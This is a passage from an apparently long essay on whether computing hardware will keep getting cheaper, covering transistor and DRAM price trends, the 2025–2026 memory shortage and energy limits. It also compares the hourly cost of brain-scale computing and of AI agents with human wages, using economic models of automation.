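Shrinking transistors after 2005 still made each one cheaper, but by less each time. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated what a customer would pay in 2020 for the same number of transistors, enough for one very large chip, at successive generations of chip technology. The industry names each generation by a length in nanometres, which no longer matches any part of the transistor.

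| Generation | Start of mass production | Estimated price in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 2004 | $2,433 |
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | $453 |
| 10 nanometres | 2017 | $274 |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | $233 |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | $238 |

Between 90 and 28 nanometres, each new generation of chips cut the price per transistor by about 43 per cent. Between 28 and 7 nanometres the average cut was 15 per cent, and the step to 5 nanometres saved nothing. A 5-nanometre wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, held about 1.8 times as many transistors as a 7-nanometre one but cost about 1.8 times as much. These figures are estimates from a cost model, and they are least favourable to the newest generation because its factories are not yet paid off.

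Others say the decline ended earlier or did not end. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, told an industry conference in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had stayed flat since the 28-nanometre generation. Intel said in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling slightly faster than its historical rate. The two claims differ partly because Intel reported its manufacturing cost, while Google buys chips at a price that includes the manufacturer's profit. Results also depend on the mix of circuits on a chip, because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, builds memory cells as large in the main version of its 3-nanometre process as in its 5-nanometre process.

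Intel's claim was about the saving per generation, which makes it less useful for forecasting costs by year. Its next generation reached volume production about three years late, and a large saving that arrives late may reduce costs no faster per year than a small one that arrives on time.

### The DRAM cell

Memory has also become harder to shrink. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. To fit more cells on a chip, engineers made each capacitor narrower, and to keep enough charge in it they made it taller. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, report that capacitors are now approaching 100 times as tall as they are wide and hold only tens of thousands of electrons. The circuits that read a cell must distinguish this faint signal from noise, so each further shrink makes errors more likely and raises the manufacturing cost.

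At its fastest, DRAM density grew about 100-fold in a decade, or doubled every 18 months. Over the past decade it has only doubled. This slower growth is the best available explanation for AI Impacts' finding that RAM prices fell more slowly after 2010, but it is only a partial one. At the 2010 to 2018 rate, a dollar would buy five times as much memory after ten years, so manufacturers must also have found other savings or accepted thinner profits.

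The memory next to the processor in an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips with very many connections. Its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, before the general shortage, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DRAM got cheaper over the same years.

### Dearer factories and more researchers

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. TSMC expected its first 3-nanometre plant to cost around $20 billion. Chips don't become more expensive if a factory's output grows faster than its cost, as it did for decades. But the expense of building factories drove most companies out. Patel and colleagues count about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s and three or four today.

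Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divided chipmakers' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to estimate how many researchers the money could employ. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year for more than four decades, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

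Their figures imply that each researcher's output fell by almost 7 per cent a year, so the industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep improving chips at the same rate. With only as many researchers as it had in 1971, the industry would have improved its chips by about 2 per cent a year in 2014. A chart of Moore's law doesn't show research effort, so a forecaster who extends the line for another 25 years is also assuming, usually without saying so, that research effort will grow more than fivefold in that time.

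### The energy floor

Landauer's principle, on which Carlsmith based his upper limit, applies to ordinary computers because they discard intermediate results. At temperature T, erasing one bit takes at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists what current chips use:

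| Operation | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | About 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Reading or writing one bit in DRAM | About 5 × 10⁻¹² |

One floating-point operation takes about 50 million times the energy needed to erase a bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because each operation erases many bits, and wiring and leakage also use energy. After allowing for these, the paper puts the limit for the present type of transistor at roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips when it was written.

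*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) cites a measured doubling time of 1.57 years for computations per unit of energy from 1946 to 2009. At that pace, the 200-fold gain, or 7.6 doublings, would be used up in 12 years. The paper predicted that the trend would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, depending on how many bits a processor discards. It also describes reversible computing, which avoids the limit by preserving enough information at every step to run it backwards, but no commercial AI chips are made that way.

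The energy floor doesn't rule out a machine on the scale of a brain. At today's efficiency, the arithmetic alone for Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 150 watts. Reading 10¹⁴ one-byte weights from DRAM once a second would take another 4,000 watts, so memory is again the harder part.

The floor on energy per operation matters more for long extrapolations. Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 per cent a year, extended for 25 years, multiplies the operations a dollar buys by 21,000. If each operation can become only 200 times more efficient, a dollar's worth of hardware would then draw about 100 times as much electricity as it does now. An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts and costs about $30,000. At 100 times as many watts per dollar, a year's electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about twice as much as the chip. Hardware could then keep getting cheaper without making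 computation much cheaper.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

These causes all slow a price decline, but none explains why the price of RAM rose about fivefold in a year. In July 2025 a 32-gigabyte kit from Crucial, the consumer brand of the American memory maker Micron, was on sale for $90. A year later the same kit cost $459, according to Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026). By then Micron was closing Crucial to focus on larger customers.

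Companies that buy on contract fared little better. TechSpot (2026) reports that contract prices rose 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and were expected to rise a further 58 to 63 per cent in the second. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports a forecast of another 10 to 15 per cent rise for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter.

Prices of older memory rose as well. According to PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%*, a 16-gigabit chip of DDR4, the previous standard, went from about $3.20 in March 2025 to $74.10 roughly a year later on the spot market, where traders sell small lots. Even DDR2, a standard from 2003, rose 55 to 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Hardware makers were redesigning products to use older parts, as Popa reported in *The AI memory crisis just hit DDR2* (2026).

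The research firm Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $200 billion, 369 per cent higher than a year before. This growth figure is widely repeated, but the price rose by less than revenue. Counterpoint put the growth in shipments at about 4 per cent, but over one quarter, so it can't be combined with the annual revenue growth to get a price rise for the year. TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元* (2026) gives both figures, along with an average price of $1.90 per gigabit. By Evertiq's figures, revenue grew 24.5 per cent from the second quarter to the third, so with 4 per cent more memory shipped, the average price rose by about 20 per cent over the quarter.

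In August 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire compared historical prices and concluded that a unit of RAM cost about as much as it had in 2007. TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026) reports that he called this a "historical anomaly". Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels* checked his claim against the price list from Stanford and found that the cheapest DDR5, at $11 to $13 a gigabyte, matched prices last seen in 2008, or in 2011 after adjusting for inflation.

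The rise cancelled between 15 and 19 years of progress, depending on the comparison, partly because progress had been so slow. A fivefold rise cancels three and a half years of progress at RAM's long-run doubling time of 1.5 years, but ten years at the pace after 2010. The year was still extraordinary even for memory, about five standard deviations from the random-walk model's prediction based on DRAM's earlier record.

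### How useful AI makes memory dearer

The immediate cause was AI, which led data centre operators to want HBM and large amounts of server memory faster than manufacturers were adding capacity. The market research firm IDC (2026) adds that the three big producers were deliberately limiting output to protect their profits. All three have acknowledged favouring HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. This tightens the supply of other memory because, by Micron's account, a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

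Moravec, Kurzweil and Marshall Brain all assumed that the price of hardware falls regardless of how people use it. Their own conclusion makes that doubtful, because if cheap hardware lets machines do valuable work, employers will want a lot of it and be willing to pay for it.

Suppose a data-centre machine with 1,000 gigabytes of RAM saves its owner $50,000 a year. The memory costs $3,000 at $3 a gigabyte and $15,000 at $15, so the owner buys it at either price. Someone building a home computer won't pay the higher price, so the memory goes to the data centre, and the price can keep rising until enough of the other buyers have dropped out. This is roughly what happened in 2026. Evertiq reports that American cloud companies ordered more memory after signing long-term contracts, while PC and phone makers were nearing the limit of what they could absorb.

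TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, when total spending is due to grow by half. On those figures, the companies would spend about 9 per cent less in 2027 on everything else, including processors and buildings. High memory prices would then be limiting how much other computing they can afford.

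High demand also lowers prices later. It pays for factories and research, and if Wright's law holds, manufacturers learn to produce more cheaply as their total output grows. PCs and smartphones both caused memory shortages, and RAM was cheaper after each shortage than before it. But demand surges when machines become good enough to do paid work, so prices are likely to be above their trend around the date of hardware parity, which is the date the forecaster is trying to predict.

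### A cycle or a lasting change

Memory has always gone through booms and busts. A new factory takes years to build, so supply can't respond quickly when demand jumps. Shortages tend to end in gluts because most of a factory's cost is spent by the time it is built, so the owner does better to keep it running as long as the chips sell for more than the cash cost of making them.

Patel and colleagues trace several such cycles. When Windows arrived in the early 1990s, the memory in a typical PC rose from one or two megabytes to between four and eight, and DRAM makers' gross margins passed 50 per cent. Companies announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices fell by more than 60 per cent. Smartphones and early cloud data centres caused another shortage in 2010, but by November the contract price of one common type of DRAM had dropped 46 per cent from its peak. Prices fell again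 after another boom peaked in 2018. Most of these booms lasted one or two years.

The strongest sign that the present shortage is also temporary is the profit margin of SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. The company's operating costs were therefore only about a fifth of its revenue. The price of memory rose because it was scarce, and competition could in principle reverse most of the rise without any new technology.

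The argument for a lasting change is that this competition may not come. In the 1990s, 20 companies rushed to build factories, but now there are only three or four, and they remember the losses of earlier gluts. They are also signing customers to long contracts. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in advance, and Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year deals, as Chen reported in *Samsung* (2026). Customers also find it harder to switch suppliers of HBM because most of it is not a standard product. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* concludes that the memory market is becoming less cyclical for this reason, though it is still fundamentally cyclical.

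Forecasts for the end of the memory shortage vary by several years. SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030, and Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027 and not to ease before the end of 2028. Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts and sign contracts. Independent analysts mostly expect the shortage to end earlier. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects the turning point in 2028, when new factories begin to produce in volume. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reports that the consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow considerably in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029.

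The quarterly forecasts for 2027 in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) together add another 8 to 31 per cent to the price of memory, so it is unlikely to become cheap soon.

A shortage on this scale will probably end, because an 80 per cent profit margin gives manufacturers a very strong reason to build factories. Its effect on a long forecast depends on where the price goes next. If manufacturers keep improving their methods during the shortage, the price could drop back to the old trend and the delay would disappear. If instead RAM returns in 2030 to its mid-2025 price and declines from there, every parity date that depends on it will be five years later. The price will then probably fall as slowly as it did in the years after 2010, since more factories won't make a DRAM cell easier to shrink.

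### The case for continued progress

People have announced the end of Moore's law many times, and engineers have usually proved them wrong. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that transistors smaller than about 100 nanometres faced problems with no known solutions. The problems were real, but a forecaster who concluded that they could not be solved would have been wrong within five years, because Intel was selling 90-nanometre chips by 2004. Its engineers had learned to stretch the silicon so that current flowed faster. In 2007 they replaced the insulating layer, which had become too thin, and by 2012 they had turned the flat transistor into an upright fin.

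Kurzweil made this a general rule in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that computing had already passed through five technologies (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits), and that each took over as the previous one approached its limits. He expected three-dimensional chips to be next.

The record supports him only in part. Nordhaus found slow progress before the 1940s, so the steep trend covers just the last three technologies on the list and the two transitions between them, which are too few to establish a rule. In both transitions, the successor was already working before the older technology stalled, and a forecaster today would want to see a working successor to current technology.

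Flash memory stores data when the power is off. Around 2013, when its cells had become almost too small to work, manufacturers began building them upwards in layers, and current chips have more than 300. This saves money because one etching step cuts through many layers at once. DRAM makers are developing a similar method but don't yet sell chips made with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also three-dimensional, but the manufacturer has to make each chip in the stack separately, so stacking doesn't reduce the cost per bit.

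Calculation kept getting cheaper after transistors stopped getting much cheaper, because chip designers dropped circuits that AI doesn't need, added units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and used shorter numbers. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers takes up roughly a quarter of the area of one for 16-bit numbers. These changes allowed operations per dollar to nearly double between the AI chips bought in 2024 and those bought in 2025, just as RAM per dollar was starting to fall. A forecast based only on transistor prices would have missed this improvement.

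Some of these gains are nearly used up. Nvidia's current chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, and the number of bits can be halved only twice more. The cost of processors also still depends partly on the price of memory. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of memory for these chips, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's Rubin chip would cost between $7,000 and $13,000.

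## When a machine costs less than a worker

An employer compares a machine with a worker by the hour, so the forecaster has to turn the price of the hardware into an hourly cost:

cost per hour = purchase price / hours worked + power × price of electricity.

The purchase price should cover the whole server, not only the chips. The hours worked depend on how many years the machine lasts and how much of that time it is idle.

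Moravec assumed that human-like machines would make economic sense once their brains cost about $1,000, without comparing that cost with wages. Grace calculated that a $1,000 machine that lasts three years and works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour. If it could do work worth $50 an hour, employers would buy it long before it became that cheap. Grace thought they would pay about $1 million for it, assuming it runs most of the day and night. Raising the acceptable price a thousandfold brings the date of hardware parity forward by ten doublings of price-performance, or 17 years at the recent doubling time of 1.7 years.

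Moravec set the price so low because he thought more expensive machines had better uses than imitating a person. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his brain threshold, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and could run physics simulations that no person could do by hand. He asked why anyone would use one to imitate a single human when millions of humans were available. This argument depends on the machines being scarce, so it weakens as manufacturers build more of them, and it doesn't explain why the price should be $1,000 in particular.

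Grace estimated that hardware meeting Moravec's threshold cost about $3 an hour in 2015. A worker paid $100 an hour cost about 30 times as much. Grace took the price of computing to fall tenfold every four years, so the hardware would have cost the same as that worker six years earlier, in about 2009.

Machines did not start replacing $100-an-hour workers in 2009. As Grace noted, the calculation implies a robot revolution only if Moravec's threshold is right and hardware matters much more than software. At least one of those assumptions was wrong, and the price data can't show which.

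### The calculation at the end of 2025

By Epoch AI's measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and he thought eight bits of precision would be enough. By these estimates, a machine matching the brain needs 8 × 10^15 bit-operations per second, and its chips cost about $5,700.

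The rest of the server adds almost half to the price of the chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the launch price of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server at $349,000. That is about $44,000 per chip, when the chip alone cost about $30,000. The server draws up to 11.3 kilowatts. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, matching it would take half of one chip's peak capacity and about 0.7 kilowatts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought an H100 might average 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its eight-bit peak.

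The table adds these costs one at a time, for a machine that lasts three years.

| Cost or condition added | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| Chips alone, running all the time | $0.22 |
| The rest of the server | $0.32 |
| Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour | $0.39 |
| Half of peak speed | $0.78 |
| Idle outside a 40-hour week | $2.81 |

Buildings, networks and technicians would cost extra. Idle time makes the largest difference to the hourly cost, because a machine that works 40 hours a week spreads its price over less than a quarter of the week's hours. Cloud companies reduce idle time by renting the same machine to many customers.

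The threshold matters far more than any of these items. The next table scales the last two rows of the previous table across the range Carlsmith considered plausible.

| Brain threshold (FLOP/s) | Price of chips | Per hour, running all the time | Per hour, 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $57 | Under 1 cent | 3 cents |
| 10^14 | $570 | 8 cents | 28 cents |
| 10^15 | $5,700 | $0.78 | $2.81 |
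| 10^16 | $57,000 | $7.80 | $28 |
| 10^17 | $570,000 | $78 | $281 |

If one eight-bit operation counts as one instruction, chips that reach Moravec's threshold of 10^14 now cost less than $1,000, so hardware has already met his rule. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare the cost of running a machine with a wage of $25 an hour, which they place above the 90th percentile of earnings worldwide. A machine that runs all the time costs less than that wage at every threshold up to 10^16. At 10^17 it costs about three times the wage, a gap that would close in less than three years if the whole cost kept falling as fast as the price of chips.

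These figures include only the memory sold with the chips. A forecaster who thinks the machine needs a byte for every synapse must add 100 terabytes of RAM. At the retail price of September 2026, roughly $21 a gigabyte, that costs $2.1 million, or $80 an hour over three years of constant use. At early 2023 prices, it would have cost about $14 an hour. On this view, RAM is nearly the whole cost of the machine, and the memory shortage has raised that cost from well below $25 an hour to well above it.

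### How the same brain came to cost $250,000 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a very different answer. They estimated a 0.4 per cent chance that AI would be able to do nearly all human work for $25 an hour or less by 2043. To get this figure, they multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. The lowest, 16 per cent, was the chance that the computing needed to run such a system would cost less than $25 an hour.

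Their price for computing was only about three times the $0.78 given above for the end of 2025. They assumed that an H100 would rent for $2.50 an hour at scale, so 10^15 FLOP/s cost $2.50 an hour in 2023. But they put the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate, so matching it would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the threshold in two steps. First, they multiplied it by about 1,000 because a biological neuron is more complicated than the simple unit in an artificial network. They cited an experiment in which researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the output of a single real one. Then they multiplied it by another 100 because Carlsmith had counted roughly one spike per second, whereas they argued that a neuron also computes when it does not fire, and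 it could fire about 100 times a second.

No plausible price trend closes a gap that large by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extrapolated growth of 27 per cent a year over 15 years, allowing another five years to build the factories, and got a 38-fold improvement. Epoch AI's faster rate of 49 per cent would give about a 400-fold improvement, but computation equal to a brain's would still cost over $600 an hour. Their 16 per cent estimate therefore rests mostly on the possibility that software will need much less computation than a brain. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, the software would have to run on 10^18 FLOP/s or less.

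Language models already do a good deal of office work, and the lower threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s looks much too high for work of that kind. A model with 10^12 parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, the short piece of text that it reads or writes at a time. Writing 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types, therefore takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, a millionth of the threshold. There is no comparable figure for jobs that no machine can yet do.

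### Jobs that differ in the computing they need

In an article excerpted by MIT Technology Review, the economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea of a single threshold, a year before which machines can do no human jobs and after which they can do all of them. He wrote that computers have improved exponentially over many orders of magnitude, yet machines have displaced human jobs at a modest and fairly constant rate. This makes sense if jobs differ enormously in the computing power they require.

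Suppose jobs' computing requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^9 to 10^21 operations per second. That range covers 12 powers of ten, so each tenfold fall in the price of computing makes machines affordable for another twelfth of all jobs. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, a tenfold fall takes 5.6 years, and machines become affordable for about another 1.5 per cent of all jobs each year. The share of jobs that machines can affordably do therefore rises linearly even though hardware improves exponentially, and it doesn't jump in the year when a brain's worth of computing first costs less than a worker.

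One weakness of the argument is that Hanson inferred the spread of requirements from the steady displacement that the spread is supposed to explain. Slow, steady progress in software would produce the same displacement. His timescale also seems too long if hardware is the main obstacle. He expected ordinary robots to need two to four centuries to take over almost all jobs, but at present rates computing per dollar would grow by a factor of about 10^35 in two centuries. That is far more than any job should require if Carlsmith's physical limit on the brain is right.

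In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh formally model a similar idea. They distribute tasks across what they call compute space, and in one version the distribution has an upper limit because a brain's capacity is finite. Wages stay high while labour is scarce relative to machines. Even if automation proceeds steadily, wages can collapse before it is complete, once machines and workers become interchangeable at the margin.

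### Set-up costs and small firms

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, measured how much work American firms could profitably automate with computer vision, software that interprets images. They chose vision because researchers can estimate fairly well what it costs to reach a given accuracy. From a US government database of about 19,000 job tasks, they picked 420 that computer vision could do, such as inspecting products for damage. In an online survey, people who knew the jobs reported how accurate a worker has to be. The team compared the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years with the cost of paying people to do the same task.

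One example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6 per cent of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. In the main version of the model, building the system costs $1,765,000 and maintaining it costs $243,000 a year. The computing for this bakery would cost about $240 a year by the same model. A firm would need around 225 bakers to recover the engineering costs alone.

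Vision tasks make up 1.6 per cent of pay in US businesses outside farming. Firms could save money by automating 23 per cent of that, or about 0.4 per cent of all pay. Svanberg and colleagues then varied their assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 23 per cent |
| System worth twice as much as the worker | 30 per cent |
| Most favourable change to any one cost | 33 per cent |
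| Free data, free computing and a small engineering team | 49 per cent |
| One system for each task across the whole economy | 88 per cent |

Lowering the price of cloud computing from 34 cents an hour to 10 cents made little difference. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, because most tasks take up only a small part of a few people's time.

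The study also supports one part of Hanson's argument, which is that system costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise in a straight line. In the study, the cost at which automation becomes worthwhile varies with wages, firm size and how much of a job each task takes up, so the result doesn't depend on guesses about brains. If system costs halved every year, tasks accounting for half of the pay for vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if costs fell by 10 per cent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

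These percentages are less certain than the pattern. The engineering costs come from one earlier case study, and about 40 per cent of the tasks need higher accuracy than any in the data used for the cost model. Svanberg and colleagues also assumed that most firms would have to adapt a system to their own needs. A bakery can now send a photograph to a general-purpose model for a small fee, which moves many tasks closer to the last two rows of the table. Someone still has to install the camera, connect it to the work and deal with the mistakes.

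Firms can also automate part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) returned to vision tasks, surveyed 3,778 people who knew the jobs, and let each firm choose how accurate a system to buy. Good accuracy is often cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so leaving the difficult cases to people is often cheaper. Individual firms would save about 11 per cent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. That share rises sharply when many firms use one system.

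Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the 2024 study, argues that firms first automate the tasks where doing so is already profitable, which causes significant disruption. The pace then slows, because automating the remaining tasks becomes profitable only once AI is much cheaper or sold in new ways.

### What AI agents cost per task

Employers can now estimate the price of machine labour for office work from what an AI agent costs to run, without needing a brain threshold. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in several occupations. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88 per cent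 less time. However, the agents' work was often not good enough, and the saving depends on fixing that.

An employer can allow for failures with a simple rule. Let a be the cost of an agent's attempt, c the cost of checking it, p the chance that it succeeds and h the cost of having a person do the task. If a person takes over whenever the agent fails, the agent saves money when

a + c < p × h.

If each attempt costs $2.39 and half of them succeed, checking has to cost less than about $10 for the machine to be cheaper than a worker. Free computing would raise that limit only to $12.40. Raising the success rate to 90 per cent would help much more, because even at $2.39 an attempt the employer could spend nearly $20 on checking.

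In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent on a small local computer used a few tens of kilojoules of electricity, worth a fraction of a cent, for each fault it fixed. The largest cost was again outside the machine, in the labour of writing a separate checking program for each type of task and keeping auditable records. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that choosing a cheaper agent can raise the total cost if people have to redo more of its work.

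Harder tasks cost more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and engineering tasks in June and July. The average cost of one attempt ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest score, 0.790, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 an attempt, so Opus cost more than five times as much for a slightly higher score. Even $89.90 is little more than an hour's pay for many engineers, but an employer who wants the best of three attempts has to pay for all three.

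Cheaper hardware and better algorithms have sharply reduced the price of a token for a given level of ability, but agents use far more tokens. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), an agent doing a programming task uses about 3,500 times as many as a model answering a single reasoning question. Offsetting that would take nearly 12 halvings of the price per token, or 20 years if tokens got cheaper only as fast as chips. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since repairing a program is worth more than answering a question about one, but it shows that the cost of a task can rise even as the price per token falls.

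The fairest way to compare an agent's cost with a wage is to divide the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. An agent that spends $20 on a job that takes a programmer two hours costs $10 an hour. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that forecasters usually leave this figure out. They extend the trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, without asking what those tasks cost. If both length and cost triple each year, the hourly rate stays the same. If cost grows faster, agents take on longer jobs but become less competitive. Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions about which is happening.

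### Wages tied to the price of computing

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, their owners gain by using them where they are most valuable and hiring people for the rest. Suppose an hour on a powerful computer can produce either a chip design worth $100 or an hour of bookkeeping. The owner should use the computer for the chip design and hire a bookkeeper for anything up to $100. Moravec made the same point about supercomputers in 1998.

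Comparative advantage secures the bookkeeper a job but not a particular wage, because the wage depends on computers being scarce. When there are enough computers to do all the valuable chip design, the next hour of computing might be worth only $5, and nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than that.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, developed this into a model of the whole economy. For each kind of work,

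work done = human labour + computing / α,

where α is the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human labour. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He also distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy might be a bottleneck, while live performance might be supplementary.

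In the long run, computers do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, its output would stay fixed and hold back everything else. Once computers and people do the same work, the wage equals the value of the computing that would replace the worker:

wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to replace the worker.

Supplementary work might remain entirely human, but its pay stays below the same limit, since a higher wage would make the work worth automating. Although people still earn wages, labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing grows.

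On the figures above, a worker whose job takes 10^15 FLOP/s would compete with a machine costing $0.78 an hour. Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more in real terms than before automation. They could always set up their own economy without AI and produce what they do now, so a competitive market has to offer them at least as much. Wages might fall in money terms, but the prices of things machines make would fall further. The argument depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If machines also compete with people for land or energy, wages alone could fall below their old level.

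How this affects workers along the way depends on whether computing or algorithms are scarce. If computing is scarce, firms automate the least demanding tasks first and wages adjust gradually, much as Hanson expected. If computing is plentiful but algorithms are missing, each new algorithm can take over a kind of work as soon as it appears, and wages for that work can drop suddenly. A threshold of 10^15 suggests sudden drops, because hardware at that level already costs much less than most workers in rich countries, while a threshold of 10^20 suggests gradual adjustment.

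Machines can be cheaper than workers and still be too scarce to replace them. According to Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips was about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could supply enough computing for about five million brains if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 50,000 if each needs 10^17. Marshall Brain's forecast concerned a workforce of 114 million. Buying chips for all those jobs at once would also raise chip prices, as demand for AI has already raised the price of memory.

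Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion*, where they doubt that computing will keep growing as he assumes. They argue that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people, so full automation could remain unattractive long after it becomes possible. Their main example is ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which they put the best AI score at 16 per cent and the average human score at 62 per cent. The example is already dated, because later models have scored well above 16 per cent, but their point about cost still applies to tasks where each further gain in accuracy takes much more computing.

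### Robot bodies

A machine that does the work of a cleaner or a builder also needs a body, and the price of motors, joints and hands doesn't follow the price of chips. Marshall Brain's hypothetical $10,000 robot would cost about 50 cents an hour if it worked 18 hours a day for three years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders left about $8 of their $25-an-hour budget for the body. On Brain's schedule, $8 an hour would pay for a robot costing nearly $160,000, or about $50,000 if it worked 40 hours a week over the same three years, not counting repairs and energy.

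An employer could therefore afford quite an expensive robot body if it did the work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more worried about robots' ability than their price. In 2023, when they wrote, robots still struggled with walking, which an ant manages with about 250,000 neurons. They gave a 60 per cent chance that someone would develop cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale by 2043, assuming the earlier steps on their list had succeeded.

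The difficulty with movement is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often need far more computing power for things people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, than for things people find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's equations by giving physical tasks a separate, higher computing requirement. If that requirement is high enough relative to the supply of computing, people keep doing the physical bottleneck work for a long time, or permanently if the supply stops growing. Cleaners and builders would then have the scarce skill, and the price of computing would not yet limit their wages.

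## What a hardware price trend leaves out

A machine that costs 78 cents an hour cannot replace a worker until someone has written software that lets it do the job. Moravec claimed in 1998 that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. If he was right, a forecaster can estimate when capable machines will arrive from the price of computing alone.

### Moravec's case for hardware

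Moravec took his best evidence from computer vision, where thirty years of work had shown roughly what each level of computing power could achieve:

| Computing power | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a patch of grey shades, as guided missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense its surroundings coarsely in three dimensions |
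| 10,000 MIPS | Find objects in clutter |

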